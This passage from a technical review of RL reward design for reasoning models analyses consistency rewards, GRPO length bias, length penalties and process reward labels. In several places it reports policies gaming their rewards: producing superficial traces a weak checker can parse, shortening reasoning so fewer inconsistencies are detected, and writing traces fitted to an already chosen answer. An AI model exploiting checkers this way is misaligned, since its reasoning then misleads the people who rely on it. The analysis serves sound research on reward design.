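Agreement rose from 57.9% to 82.4%. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 57.0% on videos like those in training, and from 46.7% to 53.4% on the hardest test set, which has new settings and kinds of task. But dropping the penalty alone accounted for 12.1 of the 24.5 points gained in agreement and 4.6 of the 6.7 points gained in accuracy on the hardest set.

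Higher agreement did not always bring higher accuracy. In one variant, the slow copy wrote its own answer from the trace, and the response earned a bonus if that answer was correct. This produced the highest agreement, 86.4%, but accuracy on every test set was slightly lower than with neither the penalty nor a bonus. Another variant gave a bonus proportional to the probability instead of a fixed one. It did worse than the fixed bonus on every measure, perhaps because it made the policy optimize for small differences in an imperfect score.

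### A small classifier for agreement

Cao and colleagues trained a separate model to detect disagreement. They treat this as an entailment task, in which the model decides whether a statement of the final answer follows from the question and the trace. They took about 90,000 of the responses GPT-5 had labelled and used 80% of them to fine-tune ModernBERT, a compact text classifier that takes much less compute to run than a language-model judge.

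On the remaining responses, the classifier agreed with GPT-5 97% of the time for puzzles, 89% for spatial questions and 81% for mathematics. In mathematics, it missed about a quarter of the inconsistent responses. The classifier outputs a probability that the trace and answer agree, which is used as the consistency reward.

For the larger Qwen2.5-VL model (7 billion parameters), inconsistency fell and accuracy rose on all five benchmarks. On PuzzleVQA, a set of visual patterns, inconsistency fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, though accuracy rose by only half a point. Across all four models, inconsistency fell in 17 of 20 comparisons and accuracy rose in 15.

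The three comparisons in which inconsistency grew all involved smaller models:

| Model and benchmark | Inconsistency without the reward | Inconsistency with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MathVista | 10.05% | 15.08% | 59.40% | 61.30% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, MathVision | 46.96% | 54.78% | 15.36% | 11.71% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, AlgoPuzzleVQA | 96.55% | 99.09% | 29.39% | 28.28% |

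Cao and colleagues suggest that the empty or incomplete traces of small models leave little reasoning for a consistency reward to improve. This explanation fits the 2-billion-parameter model better than the 3-billion-parameter one, whose traces on MathVista agreed with its answers 90% of the time before the researchers added the reward. The classifier's weakness in mathematics may have contributed, since two of the three regressions were on mathematical benchmarks.

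### How one reward can drown another

With two rewards, a developer has to decide when to combine them. The simplest method adds them for each response and then computes advantages from the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the other earns both rewards, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between the two cases.

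Liu and colleagues instead compute a separate advantage for each reward and then add the advantages. Cao and colleagues do much the same, with accuracy and format together as the task reward:

> Advantage = α × (task reward − its mean)/(its standard deviation) + β × (consistency reward − its mean)/(its standard deviation)

The following invented groups show what this changes. Consistency has a weight of 0.1 under both methods, and format is left out.

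| Group | Accuracy | Consistency score | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if normalised separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed answers | 1 | 1 | +1.09 | +1.10 |
| | 1 | 0 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| | 0 | 1 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −1.10 |
| All answers right | 1 | 0.99 | +1.34 | +0.13 |
| | 1 | 0.97 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| | 1 | 0.95 | −0.45 | −0.04 |
| | 1 | 0.93 | −1.34 | −0.13 |

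In the mixed group, the two methods barely differ, and accuracy outweighs consistency under both. A right answer with a contradictory trace still gets an advantage of +0.90, which a larger weight on consistency would fix. In the second group, accuracy has no effect, and summing the rewards before normalising stretches tiny differences in the consistency score into full-sized advantages. A smaller weight would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation would stretch the differences again, whereas with separate normalisation the weight still applies. Late in training, when the policy gets most questions right, many groups are like this one, so under summing first, consistency comes to dominate the updates.

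Cao and colleagues tested both methods on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model. Summing the rewards first gave lower accuracy than separate normalisation on all five benchmarks, by about 1 to 3 points. It also nearly eliminated inconsistency on three of them. On MathVista, the inconsistency rate was 0.5%, compared with 6.5% for separate normalisation. This pattern would be expected if the consistency reward had dominated training. Someone who cared mainly about agreement between the reasoning and the answer might still prefer summing first.

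Cao and colleagues multiply the consistency reward by a weight that gradually decays in some runs, but normalising that reward separately cancels the weight, because it divides by the standard deviation. Taken literally, their formula means that the decay has no effect until the reward is switched off, and that only β controls the reward's strength.

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, identify a more general limit of separate normalisation. It gives a reward extra weight on questions where that reward varies little. This hardly matters for a yes-or-no reward, since with four responses the standard deviation is either zero or a little over half a point. But a continuous score, like the output of Cao and colleagues' classifier, may vary by only a few hundredths. Normalisation then amplifies differences that may be noise, although a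 small β limits the effect.

Neither method can use a score that is the same for every response in a group. Kancheti and colleagues give this case as a reason to normalise separately, but the advantage from such a score is zero either way. Their experiments still favour separate normalisation:

| How the rewards are combined | Average accuracy | Inconsistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
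| Consistency and grounding added before normalising | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and grounding multiplied in | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Consistency only, normalised separately | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Consistency and grounding, normalised separately | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Grounding here means that the trace describes the image correctly. Multiplication did badly, probably because it gives a right answer with a contradictory trace no more accuracy reward than a wrong answer, so the policy loses information about which answers are right.

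In the last two rows, the weight on consistency adjusts automatically. Kancheti and colleagues set a target of 95% agreement among correct responses, and the weight rises when agreement is below the target and falls when it is above. With all the weights fixed at 1, the model reached 66.3% accuracy and 1.1% inconsistency, so most of the improvement does not depend on the adjustment. The table doesn't fully isolate the effect of normalisation, because the separately normalised runs also differ in their rewards and weights.

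### Law and medicine

Lin and colleagues chose law and medicine because these fields have many exam questions but few programs that can check reasoning. A judge of legal reasoning would need to know the law. Their method, CLARity, avoids this by having an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model list the options that the trace presents as correct. The method penalizes the policy if that list differs from its answer, or if the checker can't find clear verdicts in the trace.

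The first stage of training, which lasts 15 steps, rewards the policy for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not it answers correctly. This makes its verdicts easy for the checker to find. The second stage drops the layout requirement and rewards correct answers and consistency. The researchers also break easy questions into separate statements and regroup these into harder questions.

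| Training | Agreement | Accuracy | Right and in agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law, outcome-only | 69.3% | 58.5% | 45.0% |
| Law, CLARity | 94.1% | 56.4% | 54.4% |
| Medicine, outcome-only | 81.3% | 63.6% | 57.8% |
| Medicine, CLARity | 89.5% | 66.2% | 63.3% |

The 7.5-point improvement that Lin and colleagues report is in the last column. Ordinary accuracy fell in law, rose in medicine and hardly changed on average, from 61.1% to 61.3%. Without the regrouped questions, average accuracy was 59.3%, below that of outcome-only training. In these figures, training for consistency taught the model to agree with itself but lowered its accuracy, and the regrouped questions made up for the loss. The paper's title makes a broader claim, that consistency alone can teach.

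An expert in each field rated 50 responses on a five-point scale. The ratings for correctness, professionalism and readability rose by 0.1 on average in law and by about 0.3 in medicine. These differences are small for one rater per field and 50 responses, but they give no sign that explanations got worse as the policy became more consistent.

This happened when Lin and colleagues left out the first stage. The traces became much shorter, and the policy increasingly discussed the options as a whole, even on questions that needed a detailed analysis. Simple reasoning gives a checker fewer chances to find an inconsistency. A weak checker caused a similar problem. When the researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the checker, the policy moved towards superficial traces that the checker could parse. That model found 40% of the inconsistencies that DeepSeek-V3 had identified, compared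 with 94% for the 7-billion-parameter checker and 21% for a model with half a billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter checker lengthened training from about 8 hours to a day or more.

### Wrong reasoning that agrees with its answer

Reasoning can agree with the answer and still be invalid. The traces below are responses to the question "What is 15% of 80, plus 7?", whose correct answer is 19. A correct answer earns 1 point, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer earns a bonus of 0.5. In the last column, agreement earns the bonus only if the answer is correct.

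| Trace | Final answer | Reward with an unconditional bonus | Reward with a conditional bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "15% of 80 is 12. 12 + 7 = 19." | 19 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "15% of 80 is 14. 14 + 7 = 21." | 21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "15% of 80 is 12. 12 + 7 = 19." | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| "15% of 80 is 14. 14 + 7 = 21." | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| "15% of 80 is 14. 14 + 7 = 19." | 19 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "The answer is 19." | 19 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

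If the bonus for agreement between reasoning and answer doesn't depend on the answer being correct, faulty reasoning with a matching wrong answer gets a higher reward than a valid derivation whose answer the model miscopies. When every response to a question is wrong, the bonus alone determines which mistakes are reinforced, as with Yu and colleagues' reward for sufficiency.

In practice, rewarding consistency also seems to increase the number of responses that are consistent but wrong. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues restrict the consistency reward to correct answers. Of 2,114 responses to the law questions, CLARity produced 526 more consistent ones than outcome-only training, and 327 of those had wrong answers. In Cao and colleagues' breakdown for MathVision, responses that were consistent and correct rose from 9% to 15%, while those that were consistent and wrong rose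 from 30% to 54%. The breakdown does not match their overall inconsistency rate for that benchmark, so the sizes of these increases are uncertain. On PuzzleVQA, however, nearly all the additional consistent responses were correct.

A more sensitive judge can make this worse. When Cao and colleagues replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini during training on spatial questions, inconsistency fell further, from 7.4% to 6.0%. But accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 75.3%, below the accuracy of outcome-only training. Consistent but wrong responses rose from 19% to 22%.

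Chen, Ge and colleagues give the bonus only when the answer is correct, as do Kancheti and colleagues, to avoid rewarding wrong answers that match their reasoning. This also makes the bonus correlate closely with the accuracy reward. If half of all responses are right and 80% of those are consistent, the correlation is 0.82, so much of the bonus rewards correctness a second time. That should make the bonus less likely to pull the policy away from right answers.

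Liu and colleagues tested the same idea with a bonus for short responses. The policy learned to be brief within about 100 steps, but its accuracy dropped, and halving the bonus's weight made little difference. When they gave the bonus only for correct responses and normalised it separately, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though more responses exceeded the length limit.

When the agreement reward is conditional, a valid derivation with the wrong final answer gets no reward, as the third row of the table shows, so training still discourages sound reasoning in that case. ACRE's second attempt partly corrects for this. ACRE also gives a reward of 0.3 when both answers are the same wrong option. Huang and colleagues found that MMVU accuracy was 65.6% with this reward, 64.3% without it and 62.9% when they raised it to 0.5. These small differences leave open whether a small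 reward for coherent mistakes is harmful.

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) instead measures how probable a trace makes the reference answer, then multiplies the result by a score for the model's actual answer. It uses the reference answer because the probability of the model's own answer after a trace mostly reflects whether the two agree, so rewarding that probability would also reward confident mistakes. Under this method, a trace that argues for a wrong answer should score poorly even if the model's answer agrees with it.

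None of these conditions affects the last two rows. A trace with two errors that cancel out earns the full reward, and so does one that states the answer without deriving it. Stating the answer may even earn more than deriving it under Chen, Ge and colleagues' reward, because few traces make an answer more probable than one that states it. Their cap of 0.95 limits this advantage but does not remove it. Distinguishing the two takes a different kind of check, such as Jia and colleagues' judge, which ranks the correct solutions against each other, or a program that tests reasoning by rule, which is possible in chess and logic.

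The model can improve agreement by learning to follow its trace, or by picking an answer from the image and learning to write a trace that leads to it. Both earn the same bonus, but the second would remove the contradiction without making the trace any more informative about how the model reached its answer.

A contradiction between the trace and the answer can give a reader reason to doubt the answer. After Lin and colleagues' outcome-only training in law, 56% of answers that contradicted their traces were wrong, compared with 35% of those that agreed. CLARity reduced contradictions from 31% of responses to 6%, but 42% of the answers that then agreed with their traces were wrong.

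## What happens to the length of reasoning when the reward ignores it?

R1-Zero's responses kept getting longer during training, although neither the accuracy reward nor the format reward depended on length. DeepSeek's team interpreted this as the model learning to deliberate. Checking a result, abandoning a failed approach and trying a second method all take tokens. If these steps also lead to more correct answers, rewarding correct answers will make responses longer, as Wen and colleagues' theorem predicts.

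The other reading is that the training algorithm lengthens responses whether or not the extra text helps. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They first examined the most popular sign of deliberation, the "aha moment", when R1-Zero started to interrupt itself with words like "wait" and reconsider. They gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, and found that it made such remarks before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero made them more often, but responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. Training had amplified an existing behaviour, so the remarks are weak evidence that longer responses contain better thinking.

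### How GRPO's loss depends on length

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but it then averages over the tokens. The push on each token's probability is therefore

> Push per token = advantage / number of tokens in the response

With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.01 per token, and one of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.001. The table shows this for a group of two right and two wrong answers. The last column applies the correction that Liu, Chen and colleagues propose, with a maximum length of 1,000 tokens.

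| Response | Tokens | GRPO advantage | Push per token, GRPO | Push per token, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 | +0.0005 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

When one response is a tenth as long as another with the same reward, GRPO weights each of its tokens ten times as heavily. This reinforces short right answers more strongly per token than long ones, but it also discourages short wrong answers more strongly. Training therefore favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

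These two preferences can cancel. In the table, the pushes on the two short responses add to zero, and so do those on the two long ones. GRPO's advantages average to zero within a group, so the preferences cancel whatever the share of correct answers, as long as length is unrelated to correctness.

The division starts to matter when the text so far predicts whether the response will end up right. Suppose the policy has made a mistake, and nearly every continuation leads to a wrong answer. Stopping at 100 tokens then brings a push of −0.01 per token, and continuing to 1,000 brings −0.001, so the policy learns to continue. After a good start, it learns to finish quickly, because a shorter right response gets a larger positive push per token. Wrong responses should therefore lengthen more than right ones.

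### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues call their corrected algorithm Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It sums the token updates and divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its response. It also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that gave extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. This second change reduces the advantage given to lucky guesses. Under GRPO, the only right answer among 16 has an advantage of +3.9, compared with +1 for a right answer when half the group is right. Under Dr. GRPO, the figures are +0.94 and +0.5.

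The comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO used Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on problems from the MATH dataset with a reward only for right answers. Under both algorithms, responses grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of accuracy. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed the same contrast.

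Both readings of R1-Zero therefore seem partly right. Some growth in length remained after the correction, so the division can't explain all of it, but it explains much of the growth that brought no further improvement. How much each contributed in R1-Zero is unknown, because nobody has rerun that training with the corrected loss.

Other teams had also seen responses grow under PPO, but this is weaker evidence for the deliberation reading than it first seemed. PPO is an older algorithm whose formula does not divide by response length. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five open-source PPO implementations, including the one behind *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, and found that all five divided by length anyway. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every chunk of text has the same length and the division does no harm.

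Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, go further and argue that spreading credit evenly over tokens is the main cause of the growth in length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, correct responses became slightly longer, while incorrect ones shortened at first and then grew substantially, which is consistent with the per-token arithmetic. When they used a simpler method that trains the model to imitate only its own correct responses, length stayed roughly constant. When they added the incorrect responses as examples to avoid, responses grew again.

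However, the run without growth was also less accurate. It solved 53.6% of the test problems, compared with 65.9% when training included wrong answers and 71.4% under GRPO. In a model with half a billion parameters, imitating only right answers gave the best result of these three methods (44.0%, against 37.7% for GRPO). Learning from wrong answers may therefore make responses longer and, in some models, more accurate, so it is hard to dismiss the growth as a side effect.

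### The same correction can lengthen responses

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a later relative of GRPO, keeps training stable in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. GSPO tends to shorten responses. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same image-and-text model with GRPO and GSPO, changing only the loss. Responses grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO.

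Their explanation is that GRPO clips individual tokens, but GSPO drops a whole response once its probability has changed too much. With the usual settings, which allow larger increases than decreases, this removes more wrong answers than right ones. The remaining updates then come mostly from right answers, and dividing by length makes those updates favour shorter responses.

LUSPO, a method from Liu, Yin and colleagues, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. It makes essentially the same correction to the length weighting as Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO shortened responses and LUSPO lengthened them by half or more. The direction depends on whether the uncorrected algorithm was mainly lengthening wrong responses or mainly shortening correct ones.

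Response length also depends on the questions. Under GSPO, responses shrank when the researchers trained on a set of image questions, but grew when they added a set of harder mathematics problems. This supports the deliberation reading, because GSPO is biased towards brevity and responses still grew once the questions needed more working.

LUSPO beat GSPO on every text benchmark that Liu, Yin and colleagues report. Its advantage over GRPO in the image-and-text model was less consistent than they claim. LUSPO averaged 45.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 44.0% for GRPO, but it scored lower on two of the six, and most of the gain came from a single logic benchmark.

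Some developers still divide by the length of each response, although DAPO, the recipe behind the 32-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues studied, weights tokens equally. In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained three published methods for shortening reasoning as comparisons. Two divided by the length of each response and one by the total number of tokens. Two studies that both used "GRPO" may therefore have trained with different pressures on length.

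### Longer and shorter can both be better

A long trace may contain useful checks or pointless repetition. In the standard example of overthinking, which Li, Chen and colleagues cite from earlier work, models like DeepSeek-R1 use about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, while an ordinary model uses about 10. On hard problems, the extra tokens can be essential. When Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, simply cut off the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking at around 4,000 tokens, the model's accuracy fell from 69.2% to zero on the 2025 AIME and from 97.0% to 44.3% on MATH-500.

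Cutting a trace off does much more harm than training a model to need fewer tokens. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use 70% fewer tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. In Tao, Wang and colleagues' *LenGuard-GPC* (2026), a model that compares several photographs of a scene became briefer and more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO. The table compares these results with LUSPO's.

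| Comparison | Model | Average tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSPO → LUSPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 → 11,014 | 68.0% → 80.0% (AIME 2024 and 2025) |
| Before → after on-policy SFT | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8,199 → 2,454 | 73.3% → 72.8% (five mathematics sets) |
| Before → after SmartThinker | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 13,040 → 7,747 | 88.5% → 89.0% (three mathematics sets) |
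| GRPO → LenGuard-GPC | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 308 → 262 | 32.2% → 36.1% (MMSI-Bench, spatial questions) |

The models' starting points probably explain much of the difference. The models in the second and third rows already wrote very long traces, the second because it had learned to imitate R1. The model in the first row was an ordinary instruction-tuned model with room to write more. None of these studies tested whether the traces became more or less sound, so they show only how many tokens a right answer needs.

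Hu and colleagues describe the relation between length and accuracy as an inverted U. For a given question, responses of intermediate length are right most often, and shorter or longer ones do worse. This is a correlation, and some of it may arise because mistakes lead to longer responses. A response can be long because the policy went wrong early and kept searching, and shortening it would not make it right.

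### When a penalty turns a right answer into a bad example

The obvious remedy for overthinking is to subtract something from the reward for length. Li, Chen and colleagues show how this can go wrong in GRPO. They use a penalty from Arora and Zanette that applies only to right answers:

> Reward for a right answer = 1 − w / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here z is the response's length minus the average length of the group's right answers, divided by the standard deviation of those lengths. The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. Wrong answers get 0. In their example, three of six responses are right.

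| Tokens | Answer | Reward without penalty | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | Right | 1 | +1 | 0.73 | +1.58 |
| 2,500 | Right | 1 | +1 | 0.60 | +1.15 |
| 4,000 | Right | 1 | +1 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| 2,800 | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.85 |
| 3,800 | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.85 |
| 3,200 | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.85 |

With the penalty, the average reward is 0.255. The third right answer earns slightly less, 0.20, so training now discourages it. Its advantage falls from +1 to −0.18 using the population standard deviation, as in the table, or from +0.91 to −0.17 using the sample standard deviation. Li, Chen and colleagues report a change from 1 to −0.17, which mixes the two formulas, though the sign changes with either one.

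However, the example works only with a very strong penalty. Its rewards correspond to w = 1, while the researchers' experiments with this penalty used weights of 0.4 or less. At w = 0.4, the third answer would still have an advantage of +0.69, and that advantage turns negative only when w is above about 0.9.

On easy questions, where the group's average reward is already close to 1, smaller penalties are enough to give a right answer a negative advantage. In another of the paper's examples, eight of ten responses are right, and all six published length rewards give at least one right answer a negative advantage. One of the six has no penalty, only a bonus for right answers under 4,000 tokens. Since GRPO compares each response with its group, missing a bonus that most others get has the same effect as a penalty.

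The worst case in that example comes from ShorterBetter, a method that penalises any difference in length from the shortest right answer in the group. It gives a right answer of 6,400 tokens an advantage of −2.53 and a wrong answer of 1,200 tokens an advantage of −0.28, so training would discourage the long right answer about nine times as strongly as the short wrong one.

These negative advantages are probably not the whole reason that length penalties reduce accuracy, although Li, Chen and colleagues call them the root cause. A correct answer's advantage turns negative most easily on easy questions, where a designer may well want to discourage rambling even when the answer is right. On hard questions, few responses succeed, so a correct answer's reward usually stays far above the average. Yet accuracy falls most on these questions. The model may be learning to be brief on easy questions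 and carrying that habit over to questions that need more work.

### Ways to protect long right answers

DRPO compares the lengths of right answers only with one another. Each right answer gets a weight that shrinks with length but can't fall below zero:

> Weight = exp(ℓ/λ) / average of exp(ℓ/λ) over the right answers, where ℓ = 1 − tokens / maximum tokens

With a maximum of 8,000 tokens and λ = 0.2, the three right answers in the table get weights of 1.49, 1.09 and 0.43. A smaller λ favours short answers more strongly.

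For a 7-billion-parameter model, Li, Chen and colleagues report that DRPO cut length by 51% and lost 2.6% of accuracy, while Arora and Zanette's penalty cut length by 38% and lost 7.1%. The comparison is reasonably fair even though DRPO also replaces the rest of GRPO's objective, because each method's accuracy loss is relative to its own version without a length reward. On grade-school problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 1,563 tokens to 356 and lost only 1.1% of accuracy. Accuracy losses grew with difficulty. On AIME problems, the small model's accuracy loss outweighed the reduction in length, according to the researchers' own combined score.

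Hu and colleagues keep GRPO and adjust the penalty for each question. Their method, SmartThinker, first estimates the length at which responses are most often right. It assumes that the lengths of all responses to a question follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and that the lengths of the right ones follow another with mean μ₂ and variance σ₂². If σ₁² is larger than σ₂², the chance of being right peaks at

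> Target length = (σ₁²μ₂ − σ₂²μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

Suppose all responses average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and correct responses average 4,500 with a standard deviation of 1,500. SmartThinker's target length is then about 3,860 tokens. If correct responses instead averaged 5,500 tokens, the target would be about 6,140, above the overall average. SmartThinker penalises only correct responses longer than the target, so a high target leaves most of them unpenalised.

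The program then sets the penalty's weight as high as it can without giving any right answer a negative advantage. In the six-response example, the right answers vary in length more than the whole group does, so the formula doesn't apply and the method falls back on the length of the shortest response, 2,000 tokens, as its target. The right answers earn 1, 0.84 and 0.37, and the group's average is also 0.37, so the longest right answer has an advantage of exactly zero. The fallback also shows how noisy the target can be, since training estimates both bell curves from eight responses per question.

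On questions that the policy always gets right, the weight is zero, so nothing discourages long responses even though overthinking is most wasteful there. SmartThinker still halved the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500, so brevity learned on other questions evidently carried over. With a fixed weight, average accuracy on three mathematics sets was 57.5%, compared with 61.9% for the full method and 60.7% before training.

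The paper's headline gain, a relative improvement of 16.6% on the 2025 AIME, is less solid than it sounds. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 40.8% on 30 problems attempted four times each, which is seven more correct answers out of 120. A judge also classified the smaller model's reasoning on 50 problems. The share it labeled pivotal rose from 6% to 16%, while the share spent exploring alternatives fell from 87% to 77%. This suggests the training removed detours first, though it can't distinguish useless detours from useful checks.

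### Budgets

A length budget is simpler than a graded penalty. A right answer within the budget earns 1, and everything else earns 0. GRPO would then treat a long right answer like a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues avoid that by fine-tuning the policy on its own responses that are right and within the budget. Training then leaves out long right answers instead of making them less likely.

This method shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's output from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while average accuracy on five mathematics sets went from 59.0% to 59.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it matched or beat the accuracy of all ten other methods for shortening reasoning, several of which used much more complex rewards. L1, which trains a model to respect a length stated in the prompt, reached a similar length at 7 billion parameters, but its accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 72.8% for the simpler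 method.

A token limit can also be too tight. ThinkPrune, another method that Hu and colleagues tested, lowers the limit in stages. As the limit fell from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed (84.1%, 84.0% and 83.3%), but accuracy on the 2025 AIME dropped from 22.5% to 20.0% and then 16.7%. This drop would have been hard to see in an average over mostly easy questions.

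Some methods therefore adjust the incentive for short responses to the question's difficulty. ALP multiplies its penalty per token by the share of responses that are right, so length is penalized more on questions the policy usually solves. LASER-D gives a bonus for right answers below a target length that depends on difficulty. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, an earlier or related version of LASER-D kept the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at 59.8% with about half its original tokens, but the fixed budget did as well with fewer than half as many tokens as that version used.

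The mildest length penalty applies only near the hard limit. When training text models, Liu, Yin and colleagues allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens and penalized only those longer than 28,672. The penalty grew steadily to 0.3 at the limit. A right answer earned 1 point, so even with the full penalty it could never score below a wrong answer in the same format.

### Minimum lengths

When a policy can answer without reasoning, the trace may shrink to almost nothing, as it did on some of Yu and colleagues' puzzles. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, where they trained models to reason in several languages. They gave the format reward only to responses with at least 100 characters in the thinking section. This rule rejects the filler phrase "reasoning process here", but a restatement of the question would pass.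 Without the format reward, models skipped reasoning steps more often, especially when the models were small or the languages had little training data. The researchers removed the whole format reward in that test, so the effect of the 100-character rule alone is unknown.

Tao and colleagues needed a stronger rule because another part of their reward favoured short responses. They gave the model a one-sentence hint and measured how much the hint changed its prediction of each token in a response it had written without the hint. They subtracted 0.005 times the total change from the reward. Since the total grows with every token, the model could increase its reward by writing less, down to the bare answer.

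A fixed bonus for reaching a minimum length would stop that, but responses would then cluster just above the minimum. Tao and colleagues use a staged bonus instead:

| Tokens in the response | Bonus |
| --- | --- |
| Under 160 | 0 |
| 160 to 360 | Rises steadily from 0.25 to 0.30 |
| 360 to 768 | 0.30 |
| Over 768 | 0 |

Between 160 and 360 tokens, each extra token adds 0.00025 to the bonus. At full weight, this outweighs the penalty only if the hint changes the prediction of that token by less than 0.05 on the researchers' scale. Above 360 tokens, the bonus stops growing, so it doesn't encourage padding as an ever-growing bonus would, or as rewards that add up a score for each step can.

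On MMSI-Bench, accuracy was 32.2% with ordinary GRPO, 33.5% with the hint-based penalty alone and 36.1% with both the penalty and the staged bonus. The bonus did not keep every response above the minimum length. On ViewSpatial, a benchmark that includes easier single-image questions, responses averaged only 122 tokens, too few to earn any bonus. Tao and colleagues see this as the model adapting its length to the question. Accuracy there was 2.5 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, so the missing text was apparently not needed for the answers, though a reader might have learned something from it.

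## Can a model that scores each step supply the missing reward?

An answer checker gives one score to a whole response, which may contain dozens of steps. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, and developers can add its scores to the accuracy reward or use them instead. Which steps score well depends on the labels used to train the PRM.

### Where the step labels come from

The earliest PRMs were trained on human labels. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution to a grade-school problem. A major mistake was a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the first major mistake were labeled correct, and that step and all later ones were labeled incorrect. The team collected 9,856 of these step labels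 on 1,560 solutions.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) labelled steps as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to check, a positive step also made progress, and every other step was negative. At first, each solution continued from a step that the labeller had rated positive, or neutral if none was positive. Many solutions then became long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made almost no progress. The team switched to labelling complete solutions, stopping at the first negative step.

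Human labels are expensive, so many later PRMs learn from automatic ones. A model writes several continuations of a solution from the end of a given step, and a program counts how many reach the right answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, sampled eight continuations and labelled the step correct if any of them succeeded. The table applies that rule to invented cases.

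| Step | Chance that one continuation succeeds | Chance that the step gets the label "correct" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid step on an easy question | 0.90 | Almost 100% |
| Mistake on a true-or-false question | 0.50 | 99.6% |
| Mistake on a question with four options | 0.25 | 90% |
| Valid first step on a very hard problem | 0.02 | 15% |

The label measures how useful the text so far is for reaching the answer, not whether the step is valid. A wrong step passes if the model that continues from it can repair the mistake or guess the answer, and a valid step fails if the rest of the problem is too hard for that model. A stricter threshold would reject more wrong steps, but also more valid steps on hard problems.

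Such labels can still agree fairly well with human judgement. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model to write software tests, people checked 450 step labels and changed 46 of them.

Other labelling rules target validity more directly but differ on which steps to accept. The criteria in *VersaPRM* (2025) accept a logical step even if it doesn't lead to a solution, but reject a correct step that is hard to verify. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and marks the first step that lacks a full justification. ProcessBench, a common test for PRMs, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference may explain why its PRM often flags a step too early on ProcessBench, but does not test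 this explanation.

Intermediate reasoning is also the hardest part to label consistently. *PRO-Step* (2026) studied models that search for documents before answering, and compared its automatic labels with those of a frontier model. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two sets of labels agreed at 0.82 on steps that gave an answer, 0.52 on searches and 0.12 on reasoning. The 0.12 is a rough estimate because reasoning made up 10% of the steps compared.

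### What the first comparison found

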